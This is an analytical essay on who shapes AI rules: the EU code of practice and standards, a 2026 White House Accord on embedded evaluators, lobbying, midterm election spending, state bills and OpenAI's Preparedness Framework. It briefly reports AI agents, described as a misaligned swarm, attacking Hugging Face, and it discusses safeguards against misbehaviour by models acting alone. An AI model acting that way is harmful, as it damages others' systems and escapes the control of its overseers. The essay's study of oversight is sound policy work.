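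The EU's AI Act only briefly describes the duties of companies that make general-purpose models and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, and 13 independent experts served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

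After each draft, participants could comment in writing and attend large online meetings. The chairs then decided what to change and didn't need the participants' consent, so a good comment from a small charity could in principle have as much effect as one from Google. But the chairs also held separate workshops with the companies that make the models. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the biggest companies privileged access.

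Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office may invite model providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". Separate workshops also made practical sense, because often only the companies knew whether they could carry out a proposed test. Because the code was voluntary, the chairs had a reason to accommodate the companies even when they found a charity's argument more convincing. The code would have covered far fewer of the important models if OpenAI and Google had refused to sign, whereas a charity walking out would not have changed which models it covered.

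The list of risks that every signatory must assess, for example, changed between drafts. In November it included large-scale discrimination, along with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The December draft narrowed this to illegal discrimination. In March the chairs moved discrimination to a second list, of risks for companies to consider, and critics took this to mean that assessing it was optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that a code shouldn't narrow what legislators had agreed. Under the final text, companies must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have a lot of discretion in deciding whether they have found one.

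A shorter list suited the companies, but that doesn't prove they caused it. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but a much weaker model can discriminate when it sorts job applications. A chair could have moved discrimination for that reason without hearing from any company. It is just as hard to say who brought about the partial return of fundamental rights, which followed the legislators' protest, because civil-society groups had asked for much the same thing. The companies also didn't win every argument, since outside evaluation stayed in the code.

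Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral all signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Because refusing to sign left a company with these obligations, companies were limited in what they could demand from the chairs.

### Technical standards

Technical standards usually get much less attention than codes, but they can determine what a law means in practice. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. Most of the standards now being written concern "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, so they will affect companies that make products for those uses more directly than frontier developers.

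A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, is writing the standards. Its members are mainly national standards bodies, which send experts and cast the formal votes. Someone who wants to change a sentence would normally join a committee of her national body, persuade it to support her, and then defend the change in a European working group. Some national bodies charge for membership, but the expert's time is usually the larger expense. An expert who worked on a standard one day a week, 46 weeks a year, for three years would spend 138 working days on it, or nearly seven months of full-time work, and the committee wouldn't pay her. A large company can spare several engineers for this, but a nonprofit with five employees might have to give up another project to spare one person.

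Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Some imbalance is reasonable, because companies know what is technically possible and will have to build products that meet the standard. We also can't tell from a headcount who wrote which clause. Still, one would expect such a figure when employers pay for their staff to take part. The EU tries to offset this by helping to fund four organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. They can take part in the work but have no vote.

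*AI governance through political fora and standards developing organisations*, a guide for foreign ministries, describes similar obstacles at the international level: diplomats often lack the technical and industry knowledge to participate, and some standards bodies cater exclusively to the private sector. The second claim is too strong for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose national members can include government experts in their delegations. But officials who can't follow the discussion gain little influence by attending.

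Standards bodies also work by consensus, which at ISO means that no important group sustains its opposition on a substantial point. This favours people who can keep attending meetings to object. It probably also favours procedural rules, since companies with very different products can agree to assess their risks more easily than they can agree on how much risk is too much.

ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023, fits that pattern. It sets out how an organisation should manage AI by setting a policy, assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and effects on people, checking its own work and correcting problems. It doesn't set a maximum level of risk for any model. The European committee is writing a separate standard on quality management because the AI Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights, while ISO/IEC 42001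 gives organisations more freedom to weigh risks against their own objectives.

The European work fell well behind its original 2025 deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and to allow publication without the usual final vote. This saves months but removes the last chance for members outside those groups to object. The Commission cited the missing standards as a reason to postpone some of the Act's duties. CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, part of a 2026 report by a global alliance of civil-society organisations, attributes the proposed delay to pressure from the technology industry and the Trump administration. Both explanations could be true, and a committee dominated by companies has no strong reason to hurry if its lateness delays their obligations.

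### From an employees' letter to the White House Accord

A voluntary accord needs no committee, and companies can agree on one in days. The best recent example is an accord on embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners working inside a developer for a sustained period. Its language can be traced to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading developers published in July 2026, calling for the ability to slow the most advanced AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list from 28 July, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon reached 1,224, and Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

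Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He linked to the letter when he named his goal, but gave other reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a misaligned swarm of agents could do. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, agreement among companies in democracies on safety standards and limits on speed, and then an attempt at global coordination. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The comparison is slightly too favorable to his plan, because a bank can't choose its supervisor.

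OpenAI's Sam Altman replied on social media that evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

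On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main clauses, which make it possible to compare the wording:

| | Amodei's essay | Altman's pledge | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Examiner** | Embedded third-party evaluators | Independent evaluators | "An independent external auditor or evaluator" |
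| **Access** | Ongoing and employee-like | Employee-like | Not specified |
| **Subject** | Safety practices, models and the training process | "The same" | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
| **Reporting** | Evaluators report incidents | "The same" | A committee of the company's board receives reports |
| **Companies committed** | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |

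The Accord kept the idea of an independent examiner but dropped the promise of access. A company could comply by inviting an auditor for two days to look at records the company had chosen, which is close to what Amodei wanted to replace. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also establishes no common auditor or single method of testing, and Stan (2026) notes in *‘This is a start’* that it sets no penalties or timeline.

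Four more companies accepted the norm in exchange for weaker wording. The Accord also goes beyond Amodei's first step by requiring an internal team to check each company's controls and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Such a committee could be an improvement at a company that had none, though much depends on its members.

The drafting history may explain part of the change. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the Accord to a conversation involving Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to Stan, Zuckerberg had sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the lunch at which the executives agreed to it. Huang gathered support, and two people told Politico that he and administration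 officials had helped shape the text. So the first draft came from a company that had made neither of the September pledges, and the others had only a few days to ask for changes.

Without Zuckerberg's original draft and Anthropic's comments, it is unclear whether the draft ever mentioned embedded evaluators or whether Anthropic asked for them. Anthropic may have pushed for the stronger version and lost, or it may have thought a weak promise from six companies was worth having and never asked. There is also little reason to credit Amodei's essay for the audit clause, because Illinois had already legislated for independent audits.

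The White House had accepted a weaker text before. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order Trump signed in June asked developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

The Accord also sets no limit on the speed of development, whereas the purpose of Amodei's plan was to limit it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Competition law may partly explain the lack of a limit. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI, and that regular meetings to set standards could raise similar concerns. Amodei had acknowledged that some kinds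 of coordination would need government support. Agreeing to hire auditors carries much less legal risk for companies than agreeing to release products more slowly.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could already discuss standards in the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Its members are developers, so they can discuss problems they wouldn't describe in front of a rival's customers or a campaigner. But a group that wants stricter methods has to persuade the members from outside. The Forum also can't commit its members to a political text. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them among those who didn't sign.

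Amodei kept asking for more than the Accord contained. The Decoder reports that earlier in 2026 he had called for mandatory third-party tests and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that the Accord had "advocated similar steps" to his own, which overstates the similarity, and proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law. By then evaluators had started work at Anthropic, so the company was following the stronger version even though it had been dropped from the Accord's text.

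The same essay describes an unusual way to spread norms through recruiting. When a recruit says he chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks him to tell the companies he turned down. Amodei claims that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for staff, and it would help explain why both companies endorsed the employees' letter. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false impression. He also thinks Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, so a race to match them could leave everyone unsafe.

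### Who is entitled to write the rules?

Even if the Accord were excellent, one could still ask why Zuckerberg should draft it. Erman and Furendal argue that people tend to judge AI governance by its results and forget to ask who set its goals. They treat governance as democratic to the extent that the people affected by a decision have an equal say in it, directly or indirectly.

A non-state actor may have three kinds of authority. Epistemic authority comes from a reputation for knowing the subject, market authority from economic power, and moral authority from a mission that people widely regard as good. AI companies have a great deal of epistemic and market authority. Civil-society groups such as AlgorithmWatch, which examines how organisations use automated decisions, have moral authority.

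Erman and Furendal call someone with permission to decide for other people a "democratic agent". Citizens can give this permission directly, as when they elect the European Parliament, or a body they elected can delegate it. Their example of delegation to a non-state actor is the Red Cross, which monitors humanitarian law under a mandate from the Geneva Conventions. No one has given technology companies such a mandate, so when companies help to write rules, they represent only themselves. Sincerely passing on the public's concerns wouldn't change this, because their authority still wouldn't come from citizens or a body that citizens elected.

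A company can still be what Erman and Furendal call an "agent of democracy" if it strengthens values such as transparency and accountability. Anthropic arguably did this when it let in outside evaluators. Such steps may make it easier to govern AI democratically later, but they don't entitle Anthropic to set the terms for everyone.

The Accord gives the companies no mandate to decide anything for the public, although an elected president signed it. It records what they are willing to do and leaves them to write the standards. If authority can pass down from elected bodies, the European code has a stronger claim to it, because legislators provided for the code in the Act, the Commission oversaw the drafting, and both could intervene. The Act's negotiators did so over discrimination.

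The argument also depends on a fact that could change, since a legislature could delegate a task to a private company, as Illinois will when it relies on auditors. Erman and Furendal think that actors with market authority are unlikely to become democratic agents, because they follow market logic, and that nonprofits are more likely to do so. This prediction is sensible, but it doesn't show that delegation to a company could never be legitimate.

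Companies have two good replies. They know things that legislators don't, and they can act before a law passes. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, gave a modest version of the first reply when he said that democratic institutions should develop safety frameworks "informed by technical expertise" (Fortune, 2026). Erman and Furendal can accept this, since they concede that listening to experts may be necessary and may lead to better rules, though not to more democratic ones. But expertise justifies giving advice, and advisers don't need to write the rules themselves.

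Speed is the better argument for letting companies write their own rules. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should set voluntary standards in parallel. The Accord took about a week, the European code took more than nine months, and the European standards have taken years. But the Accord was quick partly because it committed its signatories to so little, and whoever writes temporary rules can influence the laws that replace them. Voluntary rules are easier to defend if they have an expiry date or a legislature has promised to review them.

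Erman and Furendal's standard of equal terms is a long way off for smaller groups. In the CIVICUS survey, nearly half of the organisations did no advocacy on how people develop, use or regulate AI. About a third wanted to influence it but weren't trying to, and only 17% said they were trying. Many of the others may have had no reason to work on AI, so the 17% understates how well civil society could take part if it wished. The third who wanted influence but weren't seeking it are better evidence of a barrier.

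The respondents mostly blamed a lack of money, skilled staff and information. An organisation in Uganda said it couldn't afford to attend the main forums, and one in Nigeria couldn't find local experts to audit AI systems. Travel costs, visas and the use of English kept others out of international meetings, and a group in South Sudan cited poor internet access. Several complained that officials made policy in private. An organisation that is invited to negotiate may therefore still lack the evidence it needs, while the developer has its own test results.

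Groups can overcome some of this by working together. CIVICUS describes a coalition of 150 European organisations that campaigned on the AI Act, and credits Brazilian groups with successfully opposing a weak early bill that industry favoured. Both cases involved legislatures, where public pressure has more influence than in standards committees or private meetings.

Outside funding can also help, but it affects which critics take part. Disha Verma, a programme manager at a technology policy institute, told CIVICUS that funders in India will pay for work on AI safety institutes and guardrails but not for research into whether the police or welfare services should use AI at all. A forum could pay every participant's travel costs and still have no one there who had studied that question.

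## Lobbying, election spending and public campaigns

A group that loses a negotiation, or never gets into one, can instead pressure politicians by lobbying them, paying for election advertising or campaigning in public.

### What businesses and other groups want

To judge who got their way, we need to know what each group wanted, and private lobbying rarely leaves a record of that. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, used responses to a public consultation the European Commission held in the first half of 2020, before it proposed the AI Act. The Commission received 1,216 responses. After excluding those from unidentified respondents, private citizens and organisations outside the EU, the study had 505, including 201 from companies and business associations.

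Respondents had rated the importance of six worries about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, on a scale from 1 to 5. They had also rated six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping. The researchers averaged each set, so a company that rated three worries at 5 and three at 3 would score 4 for concern. After statistical adjustment, the groups scored as follows:

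| Group | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Nongovernmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried and wanted laxer rules, but they still rated most of the requirements as important. The gap was wider in countries with a strong commercial AI sector. A business's predicted concern fell from about 4.1 in countries with the weakest sector to 3.8 in those with the strongest, and its predicted support for strict rules fell from about 4.4 to 4.1. Technology companies seemed somewhat less worried than other businesses, though that difference was statistically weak, and both groups wanted similarly strict rules.

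The disagreement is probably larger than these numbers show. Nongovernmental organisations' answers were so near the top of the scale that they couldn't go much higher, and a company can call human oversight "very important" without committing to anything. The same company might later lobby for a definition of oversight that its product already meets. The answers also predate ChatGPT. By June 2023, when there was a specific law to argue about, about 150 executives had signed an open letter asking the EU for laxer rules.

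### How companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, studied how companies pursue such preferences in the United States, focusing on regulatory capture. They define capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Both conditions must hold, so a good law that a company helped to write doesn't count as capture.

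Researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American academics, think-tank staff and advocates, as well as one current and one former congressional staffer. They showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

Interviewees described agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials think about and which solutions seem normal, in 15 of the interviews. One example is warning that regulation would hand victory to China. Some interviewees counted Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as agenda-setting, because a company that publishes a plausible safety policy early gives legislators a starting point. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue "in the technical weeds", where they have better statistics than their critics.

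Ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Influence on academia, where companies pay for research and control the computing power that researchers need, came up in ten. A company can fund professors who already agree with it, without having to change anyone's mind. The selective release of information came up in nine interviews.

Some interviewees also worried about people moving between government and industry. Two of them independently named Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

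These counts show how often interviewees mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. The researchers didn't choose the interviewees at random, and they approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so those companies had no chance to dispute the account. Most interviewees didn't think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried that it might, and mainly that the result would be weak rules or none. Only three discussed the popular theory that big developers want heavy regulation to shut out smaller rivals.

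Later research supports the emphasis on agenda-setting. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that attempts to control the narrative were among the most common methods, often by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. In the 2024 results, only four interviewees considered donations and gifts an important channel, but two years later donations were funding one of the most expensive political fights in the country.

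### Lobbying in 2026

Federal law requires companies to disclose what they spend on lobbying each quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic both set records in each of the first three quarters of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026):

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
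|---|---|---|
| January to March | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |
| April to June | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
| July to September | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, spent $2.15 million on lobbying in the third quarter. The three companies' figures add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight gave a total of $7.5 million. Infobae explains that Nvidia reported under a different legal definition of lobbying, so the amounts aren't strictly comparable.

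The older technology companies still spend more. According to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), Meta alone spent $5.8 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, though it also lobbies about privacy, taxes and much else. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, or more than one for every two members of Congress. Lobbying on AI extends far beyond developers. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found that lobbyists represented 774 organisations on AI in 2025, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major*.

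The companies don't all lobby for the same policies. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls, for example, but Anthropic has called for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China and Nvidia has opposed them. A total for "AI lobbying" therefore combines spending by opposing sides. Companies also don't have to say in their filings whether they supported a bill, and Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) rightly cautions that the amounts can't show whether any decision changed.

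### The November 2026 elections

The industry spent far more on the midterm elections than on lobbying. Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Some went through nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in contributions from AI developers and prominent individuals before the election. This total also combines money from opposing sides, since the donors include Anthropic as well as investors who oppose most regulation.

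Leading the Future is a super PAC network that wants light federal rules. Its main donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that the network raised more than $125 million in 2025 and backed candidates in both parties who opposed a patchwork of state laws. Its opponent, Public First, wants stricter regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026.

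The results appear in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

Leading the Future had the better success rate, but it spread its money widely and often backed candidates in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning can expect 38 victories even if it changes no results. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) adds that both networks largely stayed out of the general election in most of their races, so any influence on who won would mostly have come in the primaries.

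The clearest contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. The industry's spending alone does not explain his defeat, since his supporters spent almost twice as much and he had several rivals. Still, state legislators now know that writing a similar bill could bring an $8 million campaign against them. A tally of election wins and losses would not include bills dropped for that reason.

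The attack also had a cost for the people who paid for it. Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and the network's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, later said he wouldn't give again. In South Carolina, more than $4 million from Leading the Future or a closely linked group failed to save a Republican senator in a normally safe seat. (The published accounts differ on the exact sum and on which group paid.)

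Candidates who win with a super PAC's help don't always support its funders' positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, so a politician may reasonably fear voters more than a super PAC.

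Public First can point to two new members of Congress with a record on AI regulation: Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who championed it in Colorado. But its opponents have an easier job. A federal bill has to pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and escape a veto, so blocking one takes far fewer allies than passing one.

### Three state bills

State legislation gives better evidence of influence than elections do, because we can see which words in a bill changed. A different coalition backed each of the three most important bills, and the developers disagreed about all three.

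| Bill | Main supporters | Developers' positions | Changes to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047**, California, 2024 | Encode (an AI advocacy nonprofit), the Center for AI Safety's political arm and others | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then cautiously favoured it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. | Legislators dropped a new state agency and narrowed the attorney general's powers. The governor vetoed the result. |
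| **SB 53**, California, 2025 | Encode and other advocacy groups | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. | Legislators added transparency duties and dropped a plan for independent audits. |
| **RAISE Act**, New York, 2025–26 | Bores, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and safety groups | Anthropic criticised parts of the original. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the deal under which the governor signed it. | Legislators dropped the audits before passing the bill and the ban on dangerous deployments afterwards. |

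SB 1047 is the best-documented case of a developer changing the text of an AI bill. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. Among other things, it didn't want the state to punish companies for poor safety practices before any harm had occurred, and it objected to the new agency the bill would have created. In August the legislature made several of these changes, in wording consistent with Anthropic's requests, and Wiener, the bill's author, said publicly that he had accepted a number of the company's proposals.

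A critic could say that Anthropic weakened a bill that would have bound it. Anthropic could reply that the changes made the bill more workable, and that it came closer to supporting the bill than its main competitors, who wanted no bill at all.

The veto is harder to explain. OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capitalists and several Democratic members of Congress had argued against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His veto message objected that the bill targeted the largest models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Wei and colleagues heard a similar argument attributed to companies, which have pushed for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on general-purpose models. But many independent experts also hold that view, and a governor of California has his own reasons to worry about driving away an industry. His office's records from September 2024 would help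 explain the decision more than the public letters do.

SB 53 met less resistance, though trade associations still objected at the end. A July 2025 version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators had removed that requirement by September, shortly before Anthropic announced its endorsement. The announcement alone doesn't show that Anthropic asked for the change or made its support depend on it. OpenAI got a little of what it wanted, because the state may let a company report incidents under an equivalent federal rule.

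The industry's opponents lost the most in New York, but it is unclear why. Trade groups had lobbied against the RAISE Act. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress. In December, President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. About a week later, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in return for a milder replacement. Any of these pressures, or Hochul's stated concern about vague duties, could have been enough to weaken the bill. They all pushed in the same direction, so we can't tell from the final text which one mattered.

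### Open letters and the fight over OpenAI's structure

Safety organisations have less money than developers and have relied more on publicity. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company that year. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

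The letters did more to change what politicians talked about. A group of European legislators replied to the first by calling for an international summit on AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the second in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. These responses are good evidence of the letters' power to shape debate but poor evidence that anyone changed their conduct, and the executives who signed the second letter gave up nothing by doing so.

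A more successful campaign was about OpenAI's legal structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in December 2024 it announced a plan under which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can intervene when a charity's assets are at stake, so campaigners focused on them. A coalition that grew to more than 60 California nonprofits, with the San Francisco Foundation among its leaders, asked California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. In April 2025 a separate group of former OpenAI employees, academics and others asked both attorneys general to stop the plan. Meta, a competitor, had already asked California's attorney general to do so.

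In May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. When the company completed its restructuring in October, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board and held about 26% of the shares. OpenAI had also made safety commitments to both states.

The campaigners probably deserve some credit, because OpenAI named outside pressure as a reason. It is less clear how much, because Delaware's attorney general was already reviewing the plan by the end of 2024, before most of the campaign, and Musk was suing to stop it. The coalition also didn't get everything it asked for, since it had wanted a body fully independent of OpenAI to hold the charity's assets.

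In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized the company, including Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was secretly behind the opposition. It had some reason to ask, because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in his lawsuit over OpenAI's structure, and Musk had once been a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. But Encode said Musk didn't fund it, and its lawyer Nathan Calvin reported that OpenAI had also demanded its private communications about SB 53, which the lawsuit hardly justifies. Answering such a subpoena can take a nonprofit with a handful of staff weeks, whatever the documents contain.

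### Does philanthropic money buy influence too?

OpenAI's suspicion was crude, but it is fair to ask who funds these nonprofits. Most of the Future of Life Institute's wealth came from a 2021 cryptocurrency donation by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. The Center for AI Safety has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

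In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also paying, through another nonprofit, for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics argued that the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was buying attention for speculative catastrophes and drawing it away from present harms such as discrimination. They added that strict licensing could protect leading developers such as Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had been an early investor.

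Defenders of the funding reply that a foundation doesn't profit from the rules it supports, that Open Philanthropy publishes most of its grants, and that the fellows answer to the offices they work in. Technology companies have also paid for congressional fellows. Defenders can also point to a finding, cited by Wei and colleagues, that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Without donations, few people could afford to argue with those lobbyists full time.

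This reply is mostly convincing about donors' motives but much less so about their influence. An unelected donor with no financial interest can still decide which risks get a dozen specialists and which get none. Research on influence has the same problem. The lead author of the 2024 interview study of 17 experts worked at RAND, which paid for the study with gifts from its supporters and has received large grants from Open Philanthropy. The study deliberately covered only influence by companies. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but researchers should ask experts the same questions about foundations.

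Corporate and philanthropic money are also becoming harder to tell apart. Public First campaigns for the stricter rules that many safety organisations want, and one of its largest known donors is a developer that would have to follow those rules.

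## How developers carry out their own safety commitments

Developers will still have to run safety tests and act on the results, whether or not Congress adopts the rules that Public First wants. When a new model looks risky, the company's own staff judge whether it exceeds a risk threshold the company set, and its executives decide what to do.

### From a test to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a detailed procedure for three kinds of AI ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model rated Critical could create new ones.

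OpenAI's staff first run automated tests, using a version of the model that rarely refuses. They treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because somebody may later find a better way to draw them out. The company chooses the tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold.

The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which compares them with the threshold. The group also weighs other evidence, such as how reliable the tests were, so the scores alone don't determine its decision. It can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper testing.

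If the model has crossed a threshold, the staff choose safeguards and estimate how much risk would remain. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model, but only until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it writes itself. It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. In that case it must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

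The advisory group then recommends a release or more work. OpenAI's executives can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. Finally, the company publishes its test results and the reasons for its decision, redacting what it thinks necessary. It brings in outside testers if they are available and it decides a release warrants them. Nobody outside OpenAI has to agree at any step, and the framework gives no figure for how much remaining risk is acceptable.

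### How well companies have kept their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was just over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

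A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might protect its model weights well without saying so publicly. A high score doesn't guarantee safety either, since the top-ranked company's agents attacked Hugging Face the following year.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) studied the promises made after the Seoul summit. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they graded 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%, so most could have improved a lot by copying each other. But the study graded only written policies, so a company could score well without following its own policy.

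It can also be hard to tell whether a company has broken its own policy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February and treated as High in cybersecurity. The watchdog argued that OpenAI's framework required protections against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also act alone for long periods. The text gives some support to both readings, and OpenAI, which wrote it, benefited from the ambiguity.

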